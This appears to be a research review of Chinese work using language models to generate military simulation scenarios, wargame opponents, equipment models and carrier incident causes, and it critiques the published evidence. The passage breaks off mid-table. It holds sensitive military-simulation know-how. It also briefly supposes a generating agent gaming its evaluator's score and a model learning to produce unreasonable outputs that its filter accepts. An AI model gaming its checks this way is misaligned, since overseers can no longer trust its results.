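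Other Chinese papers criticise the older methods more specifically, for the labour they require. In *Intelligent generation of combat simulation scenarios based on UML diagram recognition*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a person has to understand the conceptual scenario and convert it by hand, which takes a long time and a lot of expertise. In *Combat system-of-systems simulation scenario generation approach based on semantic matching*, Zeng, Gong and Li (2021) call the traditional approach slow and costly. Neither group objects in its abstract that hand-written scenarios test the wrong things, so a method could reduce this labour without improving the tests.

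Researchers had automated parts of the conversion before they turned to large language models. Zou and colleagues use AI to extract meaning from diagrams in UML, a standard software engineering notation. Zhou and colleagues train a program to recognise named entities, such as units and places, in the text of an operational scenario. They use distant supervision, which means that the training text is labelled automatically from existing lists of names instead of by hand.

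Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of 9.01 per cent over other recognition methods in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of the program's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real entities that it finds. If a passage names ten units and the program marks ten phrases, eight of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. A higher F1 score is evidence that the names match the source text more closely, but it doesn't measure whether the units' actions make sense. Zhou and colleagues followed the recognition experiment with a single case study that produced a combat simulation scenario.

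Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, describe an early method, from 2023, in which a knowledge graph guides a large language model as it writes a structured scenario. A knowledge graph is a store of linked facts about a subject.

### From a sentence to a simulator file

*An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for army tactical scenarios that goes further by building the knowledge graph from the scenario itself. The public abstract names every step but gives little detail, so the explanations here describe how each technique usually works, and the platoon and all its details are invented.

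#### Splitting the text by meaning

A language model first calls a semantic segmentation algorithm, which divides a document where its subject changes. A common version turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then cuts the document wherever neighbouring vectors differ sharply. The model reorganises the pieces into modules. For example, the platoon's strength on page 3 might join other facts about Red's forces from page 40.

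Splitting a document into short modules makes it easier for a model to process closely, but it can also separate a statement from something it depends on. For example, if "It then withdraws by the same route" ends up in a different module from the sentence before it, that module doesn't identify the platoon or the route.

#### Extracting the elements

Several agents then extract the simulation elements, each from its own module. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and tools. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside software and data. With one possible division of labour, the sentence would yield the following.

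| Agent | Extracted elements |
|---|---|
| Forces | Red side; reconnaissance platoon; three vehicles |
| Terrain | Village A; Hill 12; the bridge |
| Missions | Drive to Hill 12; watch the bridge |
| Timing | Leave at 06:00; stop watching at 08:00 |

A narrow task is easier to specify and check, but agents working separately may give the same thing different names. If the forces agent writes "1st Reconnaissance Platoon" and the missions agent writes "the scouts", the simulator may end up with two platoons. A Chinese patent document, *Military simulation knowledge graph generation method based on large language model*, includes a step for this problem that compares entities by similarity of meaning and aligns those that match. The document is not evidence that anyone uses this method.

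#### Building the knowledge graph

Labelled links join the extracted elements into a knowledge graph. A link labelled "belongs to" connects the platoon to Red, and another labelled "has" connects it to its vehicles. The drive needs its own entry because a single link between the platoon and the hill could not hold its starting point, destination and departure time.

A program can search such a graph for gaps, such as a move without a destination, before any simulator file exists. In this case it would also find that the sentence gives no speed, route or vehicle type.

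#### Matching the elements to the simulator

Dong and colleagues use the graph to match simulator data with templates for segments of the scenario file. A template is a piece of the file with blanks in it, such as a standard entry for a unit moving between two points. The matching relies on dense retrieval, which converts the request and every stored item into vectors and looks for the closest pair. The usual measure of closeness is

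*similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*,

where *a · b* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and *|a|* and *|b|* are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. "Reconnaissance vehicle" might score 0.91 with the simulator's "wheeled scout car" and 0.84 with its "armoured personnel carrier". If the database has no scout car, basic retrieval returns the personnel carrier, since it always returns the nearest item unless someone sets a minimum score.

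Zeng and colleagues' older matching method shows how much this can change a scenario. In their worked example, which simulates a formation breaking through defences, the method matched 16 items from a conceptual model to items available in the simulator. Nine received a perfect score. The other seven were substitutions, including these:

| Original equipment | Substitute in the simulator | Similarity |
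|---|---|---|
| F-22 fighter | F-16 fighter | 0.829 |
| J-20 fighter | J-10 fighter | 0.839 |
| J-15 carrier fighter | Su-30 fighter | 0.867 |
| Arleigh Burke-class destroyer | Kee Lung-class destroyer | 0.866 |

The resulting scenario can run, and the substitutions may not matter in some exercises. But the F-22 and J-20 are stealth aircraft, while the F-16 and J-10 are not. If the system under test were an air-defence radar, replacing an F-22 with an F-16 would remove the main difficulty from the test, even though the similarity score would still be above 0.8. People helped validate this method by scoring the similarity of words, but they did not score the finished scenario.

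#### Assembling the file

The method generates the segments in parallel, and the language model then joins them into a complete scenario, so the segments must be consistent. For example, if the movement segment refers to "Red-Recon-1", the forces segment must contain a unit with exactly that name, and both must use the same clock and coordinate system. A simulator will probably reject a missing name, but it may accept a time in the wrong time zone without showing an error message, and the platoon then arrives hours late.

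The finished file also contains details that the source text does not specify. For example, it must include a speed for the platoon, so if the text gives none, the speed will come from a template's default value or the model's guess. *An intelligent design method of kill web* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, makes filling in missing details an explicit stage. It covers planning kill webs, networks that link many sensors to many weapons, and includes an agent for "element completion" between the agents that read the scenario and those that reason about it. Comparing the file with the source text cannot reveal a bad guess, because the text contains no value to check it against. An experienced officer would have to review it.

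### What the army results show

Dong and colleagues report that their 2026 method had "significant advantages" over baselines in the efficiency of generation and the accuracy of scenario elements. The abstract gives no numbers and does not identify the language model, the test set or the baselines, or say who or what judged the results. The 17-page article may well contain all of this.

Accuracy of scenario elements most naturally means agreement with the source text. Even a high accuracy figure can mean that most scenarios contain mistakes. If a method has a 98 per cent chance of getting each of a scenario's 200 elements right, independently of the others, it will make four mistakes on average and has about a 2 per cent chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of making none. Whether four mistakes matter depends on which elements they affect. Misspelling a village's name is harmless if the coordinates are right,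 but assigning a platoon to the wrong side can ruin the run.

Efficiency is a benefit, especially for staff who would otherwise type in the data, but a faster method can also produce bad scenarios faster. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) repeats a claim from a Chinese university's website that an AI system can produce 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, and the same caveat applies.

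#### The Armored Forces academy's design

*Design and Implementation of Scenario Generation Based on Large Language Model* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for generating scenarios for equipment combat simulation, which, as the name suggests, examines how equipment performs in battle. This makes the design closer to testing than the army tactical method is. The authors come from the Army Academy of Armored Forces in Beijing, two numbered PLA units and the Army Staff.

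Their system can create a scenario in two ways. It can retrieve an existing scenario and adapt it. For the platoon, the system might find an old scenario in which scouts watched a river crossing, and the model would then change the hill, the times and the number of vehicles. The system can also convert the text of a combat scenario, much as the 2026 method does.

Retrieval addresses the poor reusability that Hu and colleagues complain about. Because it starts from a scenario that has already run in the simulator, the new scenario is also more likely to run. However, the model may keep details that belong to the old scenario, such as a minefield by the river, and repeated borrowing will tend to produce tests that resemble those the academy already has. Converting a new text avoids this dependence on old scenarios but doesn't start from a working file.

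Hu and colleagues say that practical applications of the system improved efficiency and reuse and made equipment combat simulation more effective. The claim about effectiveness is the most relevant to the scenarios' value as tests. Only an abstract is readily available, and it doesn't include figures, comparisons, or details of who judged the results or how they measured effectiveness.

Dong Zhiming and Hu Zhongqi co-authored the review, the 2026 method and the academy's design. The three publications therefore show sustained work by one group and do not independently confirm one another. The affiliations show that people in operational units and the Army Staff took part, which makes it plausible that the group intends the system for actual use.

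The table summarises the evidence for the scenario-writing systems. "Not given" refers to the public abstract.

| System | Model | Test set and baseline | Reported result | Judge | Quality it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Semantic matching, no large language model | One formation example; human ratings of word similarity | 9 of 16 items with a perfect match | People, for word similarity only | Executability |
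| Zhou and colleagues | Trained entity recogniser | Operational scenario texts; other recognisers | F1 up 9.01 per cent | Not given | Agreement with the source |
| Dong and colleagues (2026) | Language model, name not given | "Specific test set"; baselines not given | Faster, with more accurate elements | Not given | Probably agreement with the source |
| Hu and colleagues | Language model, name not given | "Practical applications"; no baseline given | Better efficiency and reuse | Not given | Mainly labour saved |

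The largest gap is in evidence that the scenarios are militarily plausible. None of these abstracts reports that officers reviewed the finished scenarios. Such a review is possible, since experts assessed the output of SGCAD, a Chinese method for generating the causes of carrier-deck incidents. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes a US Army-sponsored project that also divides the work among several agents and specifies where a person must approve the result.

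### Generated opponents

The platoon's orders cover what happens if nobody interferes. A closed-loop test of a weapon or plan also needs an opponent that reacts, and this opponent is traditionally scripted. A scripted opponent does the same thing in every run, which makes results repeatable but also means developers can tune a system to beat the script without improving it against other opponents.

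#### Writing the behaviour in advance

A language model can write the opponent's rules before the simulation begins. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University do this in *An intelligent modeling method for aircraft formation behaviors integrating LLM technology*. Their model turns a description of tactics into a finite state machine, which lists the states a unit can be in and the conditions for moving between them. The invented platoon might have the states "driving", "watching" and "withdrawing", and switch from "driving" to "watching" when it reaches Hill 12. A retrieval step then matches each state to nodes in a behaviour tree, a structured set of checks and actions that the simulator can carry out.

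Liu, Li and colleagues ran a model of typical formation tactics in simulation, which is evidence that the model is executable. Their abstract gives no numbers and mentions no comparison with hand-written behaviour. The approach is still attractive for testers because an engineer can read a state machine before the run and find out why a unit withdrew.

#### Letting the model play

The language model can also make decisions during the game. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models*, build a hierarchy of agents around DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and report that it plans tasks and follows instructions well. According to the abstract, the system makes a global plan, then updates the tasks as the game develops. Following instructions is useful in a staff assistant but less obviously useful in an opponent, because a model that reliably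 carries out a standard plan may be easy to anticipate.

Dong Zhiming has also worked on wargame opponents. *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame Decision-making Agents* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining language models with state machines, behaviour trees, search and reinforcement learning. The abstract describes a framework but reports no results.

*Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence that such an agent can play well. The system, developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, plans first for teams and then for individual units. The teams exchange messages, and the agent keeps a memory and reflects on its defeats. In one lost game, Red's vehicles ran ahead of the infantry and were easy to ambush. After several rounds of play and reflection, the vehicles followed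 the infantry.

The agent won 81.0 per cent of its games against three other programs, compared with 63.0 per cent for a baseline agent. Its win rate fell to 78.0 per cent without the memory and to 74.4 per cent without the exchanges between teams. Its win rate was between 76.0 and 80.0 per cent across three maps, so its success did not depend on a particular map.

However, the agent won 90.7 per cent of its games as Blue and only 71.3 per cent as Red. That 19.4-point gap is about three times the effect of removing team coordination. A win rate therefore depends on the scenario as well as the player, and testers who use such an agent should have it play both sides. They also need repeated runs, because Wang and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, at 0.95, so it may respond differently to the same position.

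The other three players were all programs. The results show that the agent is a strong player of this wargame, which is useful if testers want a demanding opponent, but not that it fights like any particular army.

#### How an opponent changes a test

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University measured the effect of adding a generated opponent in *IFPV*. A language model writes the battle plan under test, which is for bombers and escorting fighters, and the opponent controls the air defences. Before a plan reaches the simulator, a rule-based program checks its resources, timing and logic and returns any errors to the planner for repair. This check is a practical way to make plans more executable, which the abstracts of the army methods don't mention.

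The opponent is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small Chinese language model, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on records from their own simulator so that it would predict where the aircraft were going. They gave extra weight to the bombers. In simplified form, each prediction incurs a training penalty of

*penalty = −w × log P*,

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and *w* is larger for high-value aircraft. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69 with a weight of 1 and 1.39 with a weight of 2. Training therefore does more to correct mistakes about bombers than mistakes about fighters.

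The tuned model's average error in predicting positions was 0.18, against 0.95 for the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Huang and colleagues then tried the same candidate plans against different opponents. These are the success rates for plans written by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a larger language model:

| Opponent | Success in the easy setting | Success in the difficult setting |
|---|---|---|
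| "No_Brain" | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| GLM-5, a general-purpose language model | 66.67% | 33.33% |
| Tuned Qwen3-8B | 4.00% | 1.33% |

Plans failed most often against the tuned opponent. Huang and colleagues report that, across the whole evaluation, it raised the average failure rate by 31.8 per cent compared with a traditional rule-based opponent. The increase over No_Brain was small for these plans because nearly all of them were already failing.

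The GLM-5 result is more surprising because it suggests that a general-purpose language model can make a test much easier. But every GLM-5 figure reported here is a multiple of one third, including averages such as 0.67 aircraft lost and 62.33 shots fired. This suggests that each setting was run only three times, which is far too few to support a conclusion about a model's strength.

The difficult setting had a denser defence than the easy one, but it was not harder for every planner. Plans by DeepSeek-V3 succeeded against the tuned opponent in 53.33 per cent of runs in the difficult setting and 44.00 per cent in the easy one. Testers who generate scenarios in graded levels should check the grades against results.

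Huang and colleagues did not use GLM-5 as the opponent for plans it had written, which avoided one obvious conflict. They also link to their code, so other researchers can try to repeat the work.

#### What remains unknown about a real adversary

The experiments took place in a two-dimensional simulator in which the chance of a hit falls linearly with distance, although the paper's title describes the verification as "high-fidelity". The opponent learned from the same simulator it fought in, so it is unsurprising that it could predict how aircraft there would move. Its accuracy is not evidence of how real aircraft or air defences behave.

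Two other choices probably make the plans look worse than they would in practice. In the paper's equations, the opponent receives the full state of the game, including both sides' positions and remaining ammunition, which a real air-defence commander would not have. The attacking side also has to carry out its plan without changing it. Huang and colleagues have a good reason for this rule, since they want to score the plan and not the skill of whoever adapts it. A failure therefore shows a weakness in the plan under these conditions, not that a real mission would fail.

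*Human vs. Machine* (2024) provides some direct evidence on whether language models behave like people in wargames. It compares expert players with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and its subtitle refers to "behavioral differences" between them. Even when a model plays well, such differences may mean that a system tested against it is prepared for the wrong attack.

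*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models understand a wargame. On multiple-choice questions about the situation on the map, human volunteers scored 79.9 and the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. The gap was wider on questions that required an overall analysis, where people scored 85.9 and the best model 37.5. These models are now at least a year and a half old, and current ones would probably do better.

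Yin and colleagues also wrote 420 questions about an opponent's attitude to risk and reward. They drew all their questions from more than 400,000 recorded battles on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargame platform that people and AI agents use. Those records could help developers make an opponent that plays more like a person. But the opponent would resemble people playing a game in which no real troops are at risk, so developers would need other evidence that a foreign commander would make the same choices.

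## Military prototypes that plan tests, invent rare incidents and analyse results

Besides writing the combat simulation scenario for a trial, testers have to decide what to test and how to score it, build computer models of the equipment, anticipate what could go wrong, and explain the results. Chinese researchers have proposed language-model tools for each of these jobs. Detailed results are public only for the tool that builds equipment models. The work on aircraft carriers is meant for training commanders and analysing incidents.

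### Writing the test scheme

*A Multi-Agent Model for Automatic Test Scheme Generation via Experience Interaction* (Ren, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MAEI-2D, a system that writes test schemes for intelligent maritime equipment. A test scheme is the plan for a whole trial, including the ability it examines, the scenarios to run, the data to record and the standard for a pass. The team includes researchers from Beihang University and China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds both warships and merchant ships. The abstract doesn't say whether the equipment is military.

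According to the abstract, testers now analyse requirements, write plans and evaluate performance item by item, mostly by hand. Ren and colleagues object that this is slow and produces "overly simplistic" scenarios. Labour was the only complaint in the abstracts on combat scenarios in the previous section.

MAEI-2D uses one agent to generate a scheme, a second to simulate it in two dimensions, and a third to evaluate it. A prompted language model derives the scheme's requirements from a description of the test. The "experience interaction" in the title presumably means that the agents learn from earlier attempts, but the abstract doesn't explain it. In many systems of this kind, agents keep a shared record of past attempts and their scores, and the relevant entries go into the next prompt.

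The abstract also doesn't explain how the evaluating agent turns a simulation into a score. A hypothetical trial shows what a flat, map-like simulation could contribute. Three drone boats search an area of 6 by 4 kilometres, each sweeping a strip 400 metres wide at 10 metres a second. They need about 33 minutes, ignoring turns. Halfway through, one boat fails. If the other two split its unsearched area between them, the whole search takes about 42 minutes. If one of them sweeps that area alone after both have finished their own, the search takes 50 minutes.

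Suppose the trial is meant to show whether the boats cooperate. Cooperative and uncooperative boats would both pass with a time limit of an hour, and both would fail with a limit of 40 minutes. A limit of 45 minutes would distinguish them. An evaluating agent could find this out with little effort by simulating both kinds of boat under each limit, and the generating agent could then adjust the limit.

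A two-dimensional simulation is adequate for this because the answer depends on positions and speeds. It would be poorly suited to testing whether a boat's camera can find a swimmer between waves, because it doesn't model wave height. Any automatic score also becomes a target for the generating agent. If the evaluating agent treated the number of vessels as a sign of difficulty, the generating agent could raise its score by adding vessels that never come near the boats under test.

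Ren and colleagues say that experiments on maritime equipment "demonstrate the performance of MAEI-2D", but their abstract gives no figures and names no baseline. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), from the University of Innsbruck, shows more clearly how to evaluate such a system. It describes AutoSimTest, whose agents create scenarios, prepare the simulator, write drone missions and analyse the results. The Innsbruck team tested systems based on PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used flight controllers, assessed each agent separately and asked drone developers for feedback. The most useful comparison for MAEI-2D would be whether its schemes reveal faults that hand-written ones miss.

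### Building models of the equipment

A simulator can run a scheme only if it has models of the equipment. *GenAI for Simulation Model in Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mainly at Beihang, that generates these models from design documents. The models represent physical behaviour, such as how much current a radar draws, whereas the method by Liu and colleagues in the previous section generates the tactics of an aircraft formation.

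Zhang and colleagues present the method as a general aid to designing complex products such as spacecraft. Their test case is an aircraft's electrical system, with a power supply, a radar, a rudder, a thrust unit and two control modules. The title of one of the two papers they used as source material mentions a missile's electrical system, so the method is at least close to weapons work.

#### From design document to model

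The method first uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find the words in the text that name parts of the system. In documents on four systems, BERT found every such word, but between 3 and 9 per cent of the words it marked were wrong. An engineer therefore mainly has to delete mistakes and need not search the document for omissions.

A language model then works out how the parts connect, and a program enters the parts and connections into a template for the top-level model. The connections determine which inputs and outputs each part needs, so another program can fill in most of those. The language model writes only the code for how each part behaves. The main reason for using templates is to keep the language model's tasks short, so that it doesn't lose track of a long file.

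The code is in X language, which the Beihang group developed. The group's library of models written in X language was too small and repetitive for training, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write more examples and fine-tuned a Chinese coding model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, on the combined set. They describe no check on the extra examples before training, so any habitual mistakes GPT-3.5 made in this unfamiliar language could have passed into the fine-tuned model.

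#### How they checked the output

To check a generated part, the team can connect it to correct models of the other parts and run the simulation. The part scores 1 if its outputs are right. If they are wrong, its score depends on how close it came. For the behaviour code, the measure of closeness is

*αᵐ × βⁿ*,

where *m* is the number of syntax errors and *n* the number of errors in the simulation's logic. For a part with one state, *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, so a single logic error reduces this measure to 0.1. The penalties are milder for longer parts. With four states, one logic error leaves it at about 0.56.

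The formula gives logic errors more weight than syntax errors because they are harder to find. A syntax checker or compiler catches most syntax errors, but Zhang and colleagues say that people must find logic errors by manual inspection. Code that makes a thrust unit draw more power when told to slow down might still compile. The formula gives all logic errors the same weight, so reversing a command counts no more than getting a delay slightly wrong.

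The team generated 20 complete sets of models under each condition and averaged the scores.

| Language model | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7b | 0.810 | 0.161 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7b | 0.825 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b | 0.870 | 0.165 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reported | 0.241 |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 0.242 |

The gain is large and appears with all three small models. The comparison with Claude and GPT-4o is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues did not try the method with either. Both models date from 2024, and current models would probably outperform them even without the method.

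The overall scores are close to plain averages of the component scores, so they can hide a bad component. With the method, all three small models got the battery, rudder and thrust unit right every time, but they scored only 0.494 to 0.518 on the radar, which Zhang and colleagues considered a simple part. A simulation with this radar might be good enough for studying the rudder, but it is unsuitable for testing anything that depends on the radar.

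Zhang and colleagues suspected that the language models were basing their code on radars described in their training data, which differed from the one in the design document. The code improved when the team renamed the module, which supports this explanation, although the paper doesn't report by how much it improved. The problem could be worse for military equipment, because public texts describe ordinary radars at length, while the features that make a new one worth testing may be secret.

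#### Correct according to the document

A score of 1 means that the simulated part behaves as the design document requires, but the real part may behave differently. The document specifies a steady 28.5 volts from the power supply throughout the flight. But a real battery's voltage falls under load, by the current multiplied by the internal resistance. With an invented current of 100 amperes and resistance of 0.02 ohms, it drops by 2 volts to 26.5. If the radar restarts below 27 volts, tests using a battery model that scored 1 will never reveal the fault. Finding such a gap requires measurements from the real equipment.

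The journal version, *Intelligent system modeling using GenAI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a framework for validating and simulating the generated models. According to its abstract, the method improves quality by 21.4 per cent. In the earlier version, the small models' scores rose to about five times their original values, so the two results can't come from the same calculation. The abstract contains no explanation for the difference, and 21.4 per cent is the safer figure to quote because it is newer and comes from the published paper.

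### Rehearsing an accident on a carrier deck

Even with good equipment models, testers still have to think of what could go wrong. Accidents during take-off and landing on aircraft carriers are severe and hard to predict, but they are so rare that flight-deck commanders have few past cases to learn from. *Intelligent simulation and decision support for abnormal carrier-based aircraft takeoff and landing* proposes using a large language model to invent cases for them.

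The system starts with the cause of an incident and a knowledge base drawn from operation manuals and other literature. The large model generates ways the situation might develop. A second model, acting as the commander, chooses among them and removes unreasonable ones. The system updates the situation and repeats the cycle until the incident is complete.

If an aircraft's hook misses the arresting wires, the large model might generate three possibilities: the aircraft accelerates and climbs away, one engine responds slowly, or the pilot brakes by mistake. Three possibilities in each of five rounds give 243 possible histories. A system that keeps one possibility per round follows only one of these histories, so the result depends heavily on the second model.

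That model seems to combine two jobs that are separate on a real ship. A commander decides how to respond to a slow engine but doesn't control whether the engine is slow. If one model influences both, the events may be skewed towards ones it handles well. For testing, it would be better if a physical simulation or a random draw determined the events and the commander model chose only the response.

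An earlier abstract of the same study, *Research on Intelligent Simulation and Decision Support for Carrier-based Aircraft*, gives the study's purpose as training commanders and building a database of emergencies. Neither version mentions testing equipment, though testers could draw scenarios from such a database. Both report that the system produced complete incidents, but they give no scores and don't compare the incidents with real ones.

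### Inventing causes, and the 94 per cent figure

The rehearsal needs a cause to start from. *A large-small model collaboration-driven method for generating special situation* presents SGCAD, which generates causes in a repeated cycle:

1. A knowledge base built from professional literature supplies descriptions of normal take-offs and landings.
2. A large language model uses these descriptions as templates and proposes causes of abnormal ones.
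3. A smaller language model separates reasonable causes from unreasonable ones.
4. The developers fine-tune the large model to prefer the reasonable causes, then start again from the second step.

The first public version of the abstract of *Research on Generation Method of Special Situation Incentives for Carrier Aircraft* (2025) explains why there are two models, one large and one small. Large models have broad knowledge but often hallucinate in specialised subjects, producing statements that sound right but are false. Small models fit specialised material better.

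The fine-tuning uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. In its standard form, the training penalty for each pair is

*penalty = −log σ(b × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])*.

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the model's current probabilities for the accepted and rejected answers, *q₁* and *q₂* are its probabilities for them before training, *b* sets the strength of the effect, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 at the start of training. If the model doubles the probability of the accepted answer and halves that of the rejected one, the penalty falls to 0.22 when *b* is 1. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of accepted and rejected answers, so training rewards an accepted answer equally whether the cause it gives is routine or original.

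After several cycles, 94 per cent of the generated causes were judged reasonable. The abstract doesn't explicitly state who or what made that judgement, but it was apparently the small model, since the abstract mentions the experts separately, after the figure. In the experts' view, the causes covered varied situations, used standard terms and obeyed the laws of physics.

If so, the figure measures how often the large model's output is accepted by the filter used to train it. If the filter accepts 95 per cent of reasonable causes and 10 per cent of unreasonable ones, an acceptance rate of 94 per cent means that about 99 per cent of the causes are reasonable. But repeated training may also teach the large model to write unreasonable causes that the filter accepts. If the filter still accepts 95 per cent of reasonable causes but now accepts 90 per cent of unreasonable ones, the same acceptance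 rate means that 80 per cent of the causes are reasonable.

Experts could settle this by rating a random sample from the last cycle without seeing the filter's results. The existing expert review is some reassurance, but the abstract doesn't give the number of experts or of causes they read. It also omits the share of causes that were reasonable before training, so readers can't tell how much the cycles helped.

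### Plausible causes and surprising ones

A high share of reasonable causes can mean fewer surprising ones. The small model learns what is reasonable from examples, and the literature contains many examples of familiar problems but few of unfamiliar ones. The small model is therefore likely to reject some causes that are possible but strange. Each round of training then makes the large model less likely to propose similar causes.

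The table shows an invented example. The filter accepts 95 per cent of familiar causes, 40 per cent of unusual but possible ones and 5 per cent of impossible ones. For simplicity, the retrained model produces the same mixture of causes that the filter accepted in the previous round.

| Type of cause | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
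| Unusual but possible | 20% | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| Impossible | 30% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The true share of reasonable causes could rise from 70 to 99.8 per cent, which would look like a complete success, while the share of unusual but possible causes fell by two thirds. SGCAD's abstract does not show that this happened. The experts' remark about varied situations counts slightly against it, though causes can be varied and still all be familiar. A measure of novelty, such as the share of reasonable causes that have no close match in the knowledge base, would show whether it did.

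The loss matters because existing methods do badly on unfamiliar incidents. *LLM-enhanced emergency decision-making method for cold-start carrier aircraft support operations* studies carrier-deck accidents with features that have no historical record. According to the paper, methods based on past cases depend on what the case library covers. The paper's own method uses a language model to infer the missing links between accidents and responses. On simulated data, it was 72 per cent more precise than a case-based method. A test made up of familiar incidents would hide much of that difference.

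Civilian work on ships shows the same tension. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization generation of ship overtaking scenarios for autonomous collision avoidance testing*, trained a generator on recorded tracks of ships overtaking one another and produced 500 high-risk tracks. They report better coverage, and that 97.3 per cent of the generated tracks lie within a buffer zone around the real ones, which is good evidence that the tracks are realistic. But the few tracks outside the zone could be errors or manoeuvres that nobody had recorded, and someone has to inspect them to find out which.

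Testers can reduce the conflict by using a filter that rejects only impossible scenarios. *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support*, a review about managing aircraft on carrier decks, proposes checking a model's output with rule engines, collision detection, formal verification and simulation. Such checks can reject scenarios in which one aircraft passes through another, while keeping those with unusual causes. They work less well for human error, because the laws of physics can't be used to predict which mistakes a tired deck crew will make.

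### Explaining what happened in a trial

Jin Guang and Bao Yang propose using language models to help explain trial results. According to the abstract of *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026), trials of military intelligent systems produce large amounts of data in many forms, and traditional methods struggle to evaluate such complex systems. Jin and Bao see a conflict between the data peculiar to these systems and the new kinds of question that analysts must answer with it. They argue that combining language models with causal inference is a feasible way to resolve this conflict.

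Causal inference is a set of methods for distinguishing what caused a result from what merely occurred alongside it. In a hypothetical example, engineers test old and new navigation software in 100 runs each, but test the new software mostly in fog, so they need to separate the effect of the software from that of the fog.

| Software | Successes in clear weather | Successes in fog | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
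| Old | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84% |
| New | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75% |

The old software looks better overall, although the new software did better in both kinds of weather. The standard correction calculates how each version would have done in the same weather:

*adjusted success rate = Σ P(success | software, w) × P(w)*,

where *w* is the weather and *P(w)* is its share of all runs. Half of the 200 runs were in fog, so the new software has an adjusted rate of 82.5 per cent and the old software 75 per cent.

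A language model could help by reading the operators' notes to find out which runs were in fog, or by writing the program that does the calculation. It could also suggest other factors to adjust for, but this is riskier. For example, it might suggest adjusting for the distance at which the boat began to turn. Turning earlier may be how the new software avoids collisions, in which case adjusting for it would remove part of the improvement from the estimate. Deciding which factors to include requires knowledge of how the boat works, which the data alone cannot supply.

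Jin and Bao's article proposes an overall architecture and the technologies it would need. It does not report an experiment, and its abstract mentions no trial data analysed in this way. The journal received the article on 10 January 2024 and published it on 27 May 2026. Most of the web sources in its reference list have access dates from December 2023, but one was accessed in April 2026 and the list includes an article from 2025, so Jin and Bao revised the text after submitting it. The proposal probably dates largely from the first year after ChatGPT's release. They also cite an account of a US Air Force hackathon on using language models in flight tests, so they were following American work on the same problem.

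### What remains for human testers

The Beihang work on equipment models best shows how much checking people still have to do. People reviewed the design documents, corrected the text that BERT had selected and reviewed its labels. They then evaluated 160 generated sets of models, each with seven separately scored parts, for a total of 1,120. If we assume ten minutes per part, that would take one person more than 180 hours. An engineer using the finished method would check only one set at a time, but would still have to look for logic errors that a compiler cannot find.

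Developers may be tempted to automate this checking too. *Explainable Emergency Decision-making Method for Carrier-based Aircraft Fire Incidents* aims to make an AI's advice understandable to commanders, but the results in its abstract rate the explanations with automatic measures such as GPTScore, which uses a language model to judge text. Such measures can compare thousands of explanations with little effort, but finding out whether a commander would understand one during a fire requires testing with commanders.

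People also have to decide what a trial is for. MAEI-2D might show that a 45-minute limit distinguishes cooperative boats from uncooperative ones, but a navy might need the search finished in 30 minutes, in which case three boats are too few however well they cooperate. In a system like SGCAD, experts should read some of the causes that the small model rejected as well as those it accepted. If the output includes a possible accident that nobody had thought of, it may well be among the rejected ones.

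## What press reports, patents and procurement records show

There is little public evidence that the Chinese military uses generated scenarios outside research. Researchers at the Armored Forces academy mention "practical applications" of their scenario generator, but their abstract does not describe any. Press reports, patents and procurement records offer other clues, but most concern command, intelligence or training rather than testing.

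### 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025, news outlets reported that a DeepSeek-based system built by Fu Yanfang's team at Xi'an Technological University could handle 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners needed 48 hours. This is the most widely repeated figure, but the outlets disagree about what handling a scenario involves.

GMT8 Press, citing the university's website, reported on 15 May that the AI can "reconstruct" 10,000 possibilities. The next day, the state-run Global Times called the system a generator in its headline, *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025). The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing the same newspaper, reported in *Chinese scientists have created an AI military scenario generator* (2025) that the system creates 10,000 unique simulations. Reuters, in a story NDTV carried as *Robot Dogs,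 AI Drone Swarms*, wrote that the system could "assess" 10,000 battlefield scenarios, but said it could not verify the claim.

| Account | What the system does | What takes people 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
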